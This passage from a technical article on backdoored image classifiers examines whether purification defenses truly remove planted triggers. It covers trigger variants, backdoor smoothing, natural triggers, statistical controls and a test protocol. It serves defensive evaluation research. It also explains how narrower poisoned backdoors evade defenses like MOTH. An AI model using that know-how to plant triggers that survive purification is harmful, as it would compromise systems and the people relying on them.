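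These percentages overstate how precise the backdoors are. The largest tolerated change fell from 7.76 to 6.68 in the first case, a reduction of only 14%, and to 6.36 in the second, a reduction of 18%. The exponent in the formula magnifies these reductions. A 6×6 colour patch has 108 values, so the exponent is about 10.4, and a trigger that tolerates 82% of the largest possible change has an exclusivity of about 1 − 0.82^10.4, or 87%.

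Even so, the narrower backdoors survived purification much better. The researchers purified the models with MOTH, a method that searches for small patterns that turn one class into another and trains the model to ignore them. The ASR of the training trigger on CIFAR-10 after MOTH was as follows (in percent):

| Trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Narrower backdoor, poisoned data only | Narrower backdoor, attacker controls training |
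|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 32 | 99 | 100 |
| Blended | 34 | 96 | 100 |
| ISSBA | 1 | 88 | 99 |
| Input-aware | 10 | 92 | 98 |

Greater sensitivity helped these backdoors survive. MOTH has no access to the real trigger, so it searches for patterns with a similar effect. If approximate copies of the trigger don't activate the backdoor, such patterns are harder to find, and unlearning the ones it finds has less effect on the real trigger.

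The original trigger kept working in this experiment, so the results don't show whether a variant can work after the original has failed. They do show that training can make a network respond differently to similar triggers, which selective suppression also requires. However, the attacker did this by training the network on complete and incomplete triggers with different labels, and fine-tuning on clean pictures includes no such examples.

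The narrower backdoors were not sensitive to every change, either. When the researchers added random noise to the pictures, one patch model's clean accuracy fell from 95% to 70%, but its attack success rate fell only from 100% to 91%.

### Random noise around a triggered picture

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, studied this tolerance of noise more closely. They made at least 250 copies of a picture, added different random noise to each one, and recorded the labels. If pₖ is the share of copies that get label k, their measure is:

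W = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ

W, unlike STRIP's score, measures how much the label itself varies across the copies. It is zero if every copy gets the same label and highest if all labels are equally common.

The researchers tested small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Noise rarely changed the label of a picture with a working trigger, especially when the noise was weak. It changed the label more often for clean pictures and for pictures with a pattern that the model had not learned. The researchers call this greater stability "backdoor smoothing".

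The threshold model can account for this if noise damages the object more than it damages the trigger. If noise cuts the correct class's lead from 8 points to 4 and the trigger's effect from 14 to 12, the target label's lead over the correct class grows from 6 to 8.

W was also lower for more successful triggers, with a correlation of −0.77 between W and ASR across 17 CIFAR-10 cases. Averaging could explain part of this. If a trigger fails on half the pictures, those pictures probably respond to noise much as clean ones do, which raises the average W. The CIFAR-10 networks were deliberately undertrained, with a clean accuracy of only about 60%, so the labels they gave clean pictures may have been unusually unstable.

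The stable target label seen in backdoor smoothing shows that a pattern dominates the picture, but it doesn't prove that the pattern came from poisoned training data. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to find patterns for every class in both backdoored and clean-trained models. None of these patterns had appeared in training, but all of them reliably produced the target class and caused the same smoothing.

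A trigger can also tolerate strong random noise and still fail after a carefully chosen change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and the effects of random changes to them mostly cancel out. If the network's scores were weighted sums of these values, the most harmful change would affect the target margin about √3,072, or 55, times as much as typical random noise of the same overall size. Real networks are more complicated, but this helps explain the difference.

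Grosse and colleagues didn't measure W after purification. In the closest test, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to every picture while their scores-only search attacked four purified models, apparently ones with the blended backdoor. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy was 67% to 70%, but the search still reached an ASR of 57% to 75%. The noise also interfered with the search, so these figures don't show how stable the triggers were on their own. Zhu and colleagues don't report this test for clean-trained models.

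### Where the threshold model fails

The threshold model gives each variant a single strength, but changes to a trigger can interact. If shifting a patch leaves it with 40% of its effect and making it more opaque doubles its effect, the threshold model predicts that a patch with both changes will have 80% of the original effect, enough to activate the backdoor before purification. But the extra opacity may add little if the part of the network that detects the opaque patch doesn't respond to the new position.

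Halving a trigger's opacity could remove much more than half of its effect, because many artificial neurons output zero until their input passes a certain level. For example, if a neuron outputs its input minus 3, or zero when the input is below 3, an input of 10 gives 7, but an input of 5 gives only 2.

Moving the patch can also change the object's score. A patch that covers part of the object might reduce the correct class's lead from 8 points to 5. The shifted copy that adds 5.6 points would then activate the backdoor, although it failed beside the object. This might partly explain why Pasquini and Böhme measured a higher ASR when they moved a face trigger towards the centre of the picture. However, their attack worked best on faces that the trigger didn't overlap, so covering the face can't be the whole explanation.

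Purification can also change how strongly the model favours the correct class. If it raises the lead from 8 points to 12 and reduces the trigger's effect from 14 to 10, the training trigger fails even though 71% of its effect remains. A variant 1.3 times as strong adds 13 points and still fires. If purification instead lowers the lead to 6 points and halves the trigger's effect to 7, even the training trigger still fires.

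Optimized triggers fit the model least well. They may raise the target class's score through features that the training trigger never used, including features that a model trained on clean data would also have. Their success therefore can't be used to calculate r, the share of the original backdoor's response that remains.

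## What does a test with an unseen trigger variant show about a model?

A trigger variant is unseen if it appeared in neither the poisoned training data nor the data used for purification. In tests of a purified model, an ordinary variant is much less likely than an optimized trigger to be an adversarial example, because nobody has fitted it to the model.

If an unseen trigger variant works on a purified model but not on suitable control models, that is good evidence that a backdoor remains. If the variant fails on the purified model, that is much weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone.

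### When the variant works

Suppose a purified model has an ASR of 3% with the training trigger but 30% with a version twice as wide. A surviving backdoor would explain this, but so would several other things, and each needs its own control:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The larger patch hides the object | the same stamped pictures on a clean-trained model |
| The model favours the target class when unsure | the same pictures with a neutral patch, on the purified model |
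| Ordinary training produced a pattern that acts like a trigger | the same variant on several clean-trained models |
| The variant worked no better before purification | the same variant on the unpurified model |

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) compared poisoned models with clean-trained ones in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. They trained classifiers to tell two ImageNet classes apart, then put a 30×30 patch at random places on 224×224 photographs of one class. Clean-trained models labelled 98.7% of the stamped photographs correctly, and poisoned models labelled 43.7% correctly. Because there were only two labels, every error counts towards the attack success rate (ASR), which was 1.3% for the clean-trained models and 56.3% for the poisoned ones. The patch hid too little of the object to explain the difference.

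Results from larger patches are harder to interpret. When Saha and colleagues poisoned models with a 60×60 patch instead, accuracy on stamped photographs fell to 11.8%. They note that a patch of this size can cover the main object in some positions. They give clean-trained results only for the 30×30 patch, so it is unclear how much of the further drop came from the patch hiding the object. A clean-trained model is a useful control only if it is tested on the same trigger variant, at the same size and in the same place.

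### Neutral patches

Poisoning or purification can make a model favour the target class when unsure, so testing a clean-trained model may not show whether the purified model does this. The age classifier that Pasquini and Böhme tested, for example, gave the target label to at least 40% of pictures without a trigger. To check for this, one can test the purified model again with a neutral patch of the same size and in the same place as the trigger.

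Abad and colleagues report an extreme case in their 2025 review of backdoor defenses, in which they also tested defenses on unpoisoned models. After NAD, the ImageNet models had an average ASR of 50% and a clean accuracy of 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. This would happen if half of the damaged models gave every picture the target label and the other half never did. A neutral patch would probably have produced the same ASR as a trigger.

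However, no patch is completely neutral. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16×16 squares in ImageNet photographs. When half of each photograph was covered, a ResNet-50 assigned far too many of them to a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". If the target class were "crossword puzzle", a black control patch could raise the ASR and make the trigger's effect look smaller than it is. A single small patch should matter much less than covering half the picture, but trying several fills, such as grey, random noise and a blurred copy of the area underneath, is still safer.

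Vision transformers allow a cleaner control because testers can leave out the tokens that the patch would cover. When Jain and colleagues removed parts of photographs by leaving out tokens, the transformer's predicted labels stayed spread almost evenly across the classes. The control works best for large patches, because leaving out a whole token removes more of the picture than a small patch would hide.

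### Natural triggers

Ordinary training can also leave a model with patterns that act like triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 such patterns, with at least one in every model. They call these patterns natural backdoors, but "natural triggers" fits the terms used so far better, because nobody planted them.

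For 20 of these models, all trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers searched for triggers for five or six target classes. The highest ASR for each model averaged 88% for patches and 86% for blended patterns, but only 32% for image bending of the kind used in WaNet. Natural triggers can also be small. One patch covering 0.9% of an ImageNet photograph made a VGG16 network assign 94% of the 50,000 validation photographs to the target class.

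Tao and colleagues found these patterns by searching, so a variant chosen in advance is unlikely to match one by accident. The risk is greater for variants that replace much of the picture. In the same study, replacing half of a picture with part of one from another class gave an ASR of almost 100%. At an opacity of 1, a blended trigger replaces the whole picture, so all the test images are identical. Any model, poisoned or not, then gives them all the same label, so the ASR must be either 0% or 100%.

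Clean-trained models are a good control for natural triggers if they learned from the same data. Tao and colleagues computed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on models with different designs. Most had an attack success rate above 70%, although one type reached only about 50% on some networks. A single clean-trained model could therefore fail to respond to a natural trigger that works on the purified model, so using several would be safer.

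Natural triggers also tend to survive purification. Fine-Pruning, ANP and NAD hardly removed them, probably because the triggers depend on features that the models learned from ordinary images. Retraining a model on patches found by a search worked better. It reduced the attack success rate of such patches from 95% to 27%, while clean accuracy fell from 93% to 91%.

### Comparing results before and after purification

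Testing the variant on the unpurified model helps to explain a response after purification. The following cases use invented numbers, and in each of them the training trigger fails after purification:

| Variant's ASR before purification | Variant's ASR after purification | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | purification weakened the backdoor but did not remove it |
| 95% | 93% | purification missed this version of the trigger, or the variant is a natural trigger |
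| 30% | 30% | the response may have little to do with the backdoor |
| 5% | 30% | purification itself made the model more likely to give the target label |

Settling the second case requires clean-trained models. The last two cases are weak evidence that a backdoor survived, because a variant that relies on the backdoor should normally work better before purification than after it.

As a further control, the last case needs a clean-trained model purified in the same way. Purification can badly damage a model even when there is no backdoor to remove. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, i-BAU reduced the average accuracy of clean-trained CIFAR-100 models from about 80% to 40%.

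One can combine the neutral patch and the purified control in a single figure:

excess response = (variant ASR − neutral-patch ASR) on the purified backdoored model − (variant ASR − neutral-patch ASR) on the purified clean-trained model

For example, if these four ASRs are 30%, 9%, 12% and 8%, the excess is (30 − 9) − (12 − 8) = 17 percentage points. Without the controls, a reader might attribute the full 30% to the backdoor.

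### When the variant fails

A variant's failure is evidence that a backdoor is gone only if the variant would probably have worked on a model that still had one. Li and colleagues' 3×3 patch stopped working on an unpurified model when they flipped the picture. If the flipped patch also fails after purification, that is almost no evidence that purification worked.

The number of variants tested also matters. Suppose a researcher draws 60 variants at random from a defined population, such as every move of up to eight pixels combined with every opacity from 0.3 to 1. A variant counts as working if its excess response is above 10 percentage points, and none of the 60 works. If a share p of the population did work, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^60, which is 5% when p is about 4.9%. So, at 95% confidence, up to about 5% of the population may still work.

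Medical researchers use the same calculation when none of the patients in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the usual shortcut, the rule of three:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

Here n is the number of patients (in this case, variants) and should be more than 30. The review also warns that finding no cases doesn't prove a drug is safe, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked.

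The 95% level is only a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a formula that also works at other levels. At 99% confidence, the upper limit for 60 failures rises to about 7.4%.

The limit applies only to the population of variants that the researcher sampled. If 60 variants with a moved trigger or a changed opacity all fail, the result sets no limit for enlarged or recoloured triggers. For a mixed sample, one can calculate a separate limit for each kind of variant, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for age groups in drug trials. If 20 moves, 20 sizes and 20 opacities all fail, the limit for each kind is about 14%.

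Even a limit of 5% may be too high for safety, since an attacker needs only one variant that works.

### Many images, one variant

Testing one variant on more pictures doesn't make up for testing few variants. The CIFAR-10 test set has 9,000 pictures outside the target class. If a patch moved three pixels to the left fails on all 9,000, its ASR is almost certainly below 0.04%. But the researcher has tried only one variant, and with n = 1 the exact upper limit on the share of variants that work is 95%, so nearly all the others could still work.

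The pictures share whatever makes that variant succeed or fail. If the network doesn't respond to a patch moved three pixels to the left, it probably won't respond to it in most pictures, so the 9,000 failures are mostly repeats of one result.

A backdoor's effect can vary a lot from one setting to another. Saha and colleagues tested ten pairs of ImageNet classes, each with one randomly chosen trigger and 1,000 stamped pictures. The poisoned models' accuracy on these pictures averaged 43.7%, with a spread of 15 percentage points between pairs. Testing more pictures from the same pairs would have measured each pair's accuracy more precisely, but would not have reduced this spread.

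### How much should a result change one's mind?

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change the probability that a backdoor remains. As an invented example, suppose this probability is 50% before the test. The variant has a 60% chance of getting a response if a backdoor remains, and a 5% chance if none does, because the controls don't catch every false alarm.

If the model responds, the probability of a remaining backdoor becomes:

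(0.5 · 0.6) / (0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.05) = 0.3 / 0.325 ≈ 92%

If it doesn't respond, the probability becomes:

(0.5 · 0.4) / (0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.95) = 0.2 / 0.675 ≈ 30%

A response almost settles the matter, while a failure still leaves nearly a one-in-three chance that a backdoor remains. Both results depend on the quality of the test:

| Test | Chance of a response if a backdoor remains | Chance of a response if none remains | Probability of a backdoor after a response | Probability of a backdoor after no response |
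|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good variant, good controls | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Good variant, poor controls | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Variant that rarely worked before purification | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |

In the last row, a failure lowers the probability only from 50% to 49%, so the test was hardly worth running.

Repeating the calculation for each new variant is valid only if the results are independent, given that a backdoor remains. Five failures in a row would then reduce the probability of a backdoor to about 1%. But if all five variants are small moves of the same patch, they will probably succeed or fail together, and the probability would stay close to 30%, the value after the first failure.

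### A practical test

A good test would try many combinations of position, size and opacity on the same trained models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a similar grid for an attack on a model that handles both images and text. It combined six position settings, one of them random, with four trigger sizes from 15×15 to 30×30 pixels, and reported that the attack worked in all 24 combinations. The experiment did not test purification. Such a grid measures tolerance to change only if every combination uses the same trained model.

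For example, suppose the training trigger is a 4×4 patch with an opacity of 0.5 in the bottom right corner of a 32×32 picture. The test could go as follows:

1. Before purification, choose five positions (the original one, three moves of one, three and eight pixels towards the centre, and the opposite corner), three widths (2, 4 and 8 pixels) and four opacities (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). This gives 60 combinations, one of which is the training trigger.
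2. Draw another 60 variants at random from the same ranges. The rule of three applies to these but not to the grid, whose combinations the researcher picked deliberately.
3. Train several backdoored models and several clean-trained ones, and purify a copy of each.
4. Stamp every variant on the same 1,000 or so pictures from outside the target class, and repeat this with neutral patches of the same size and position.
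5. Run all four groups of models on these pictures, and report the ASR for every variant, along with each model's clean accuracy.

With 1,000 pictures, the standard error of each ASR is at most 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a substantial response. Any extra computing time is better used to test more variants or models.

The grid includes triggers stronger than the training trigger because they are the most likely to work if purification has only weakened the backdoor. Weaker triggers that worked before purification can reveal selective suppression.

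The researcher must keep the test variants out of the purification data, especially when the defense is unlearning. Leaving out only the exact variants may not be enough, since a model that has unlearned a patch moved by three pixels may also ignore one moved by four. Leaving out a whole range, such as every position in the left half of the picture, would be better. The researcher also should not use the variants to choose the defense's settings, even for methods that use only clean pictures.

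With a false-alarm rate of 5% per variant, about three of the 59 variants would get a response even if no backdoor remained. Retesting those variants on new pictures removes errors caused by the choice of pictures, but a natural trigger would still pass this check. Training new models is a better test, because a response that depends on the planted backdoor should return when the researcher plants and purifies the same backdoor again.

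A test with an unseen trigger variant should be repeated over several training runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defense, using a patch backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half of them. If a single run shows a low ASR for the training trigger and a higher one for a variant, the next run could give a different result.

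### What published evaluations report

Published evaluations usually omit most of these checks. Of the five most common attacks in the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed, the newest dates from 2021. They mention only one case of a trigger generated separately for each picture, but it is unclear whether they mean one among all the papers or one among the most popular attacks.

The review recorded whether each defense assumes that the defender knows the trigger's size or location, but it doesn't appear to count how many papers moved, resized or faded a trigger after training. It therefore can't confirm that nobody has tested purified models with such changed triggers. *Lilith* describes existing studies as mostly testing either the exact training trigger or kinds of variation already used in training, with some work on predefined changes such as size and opacity.

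The review's introduction states that researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who adapt to them, but by the review's own count, about 58% of the papers consider such an attacker. The count is more reliable than the introduction, but attackers can adapt in many ways, such as changing how the model is trained, so it doesn't show how many papers tried a stronger or moved trigger.

Many papers also omit basic measurements. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences report an ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy. Some of the papers that omit these measurements may study detectors, for which other measures make more sense. But a purified model's ASR is hard to interpret without its clean accuracy, because a badly damaged model can also have a low ASR.

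Most of the papers also don't discuss what the defense does to a model without a backdoor. Applying the defense to such a model as a control would show whether purification itself causes a response to a variant. Abad and colleagues have published their records as a spreadsheet that other researchers can extend, for example with a column for whether each paper changed the trigger between training and testing.
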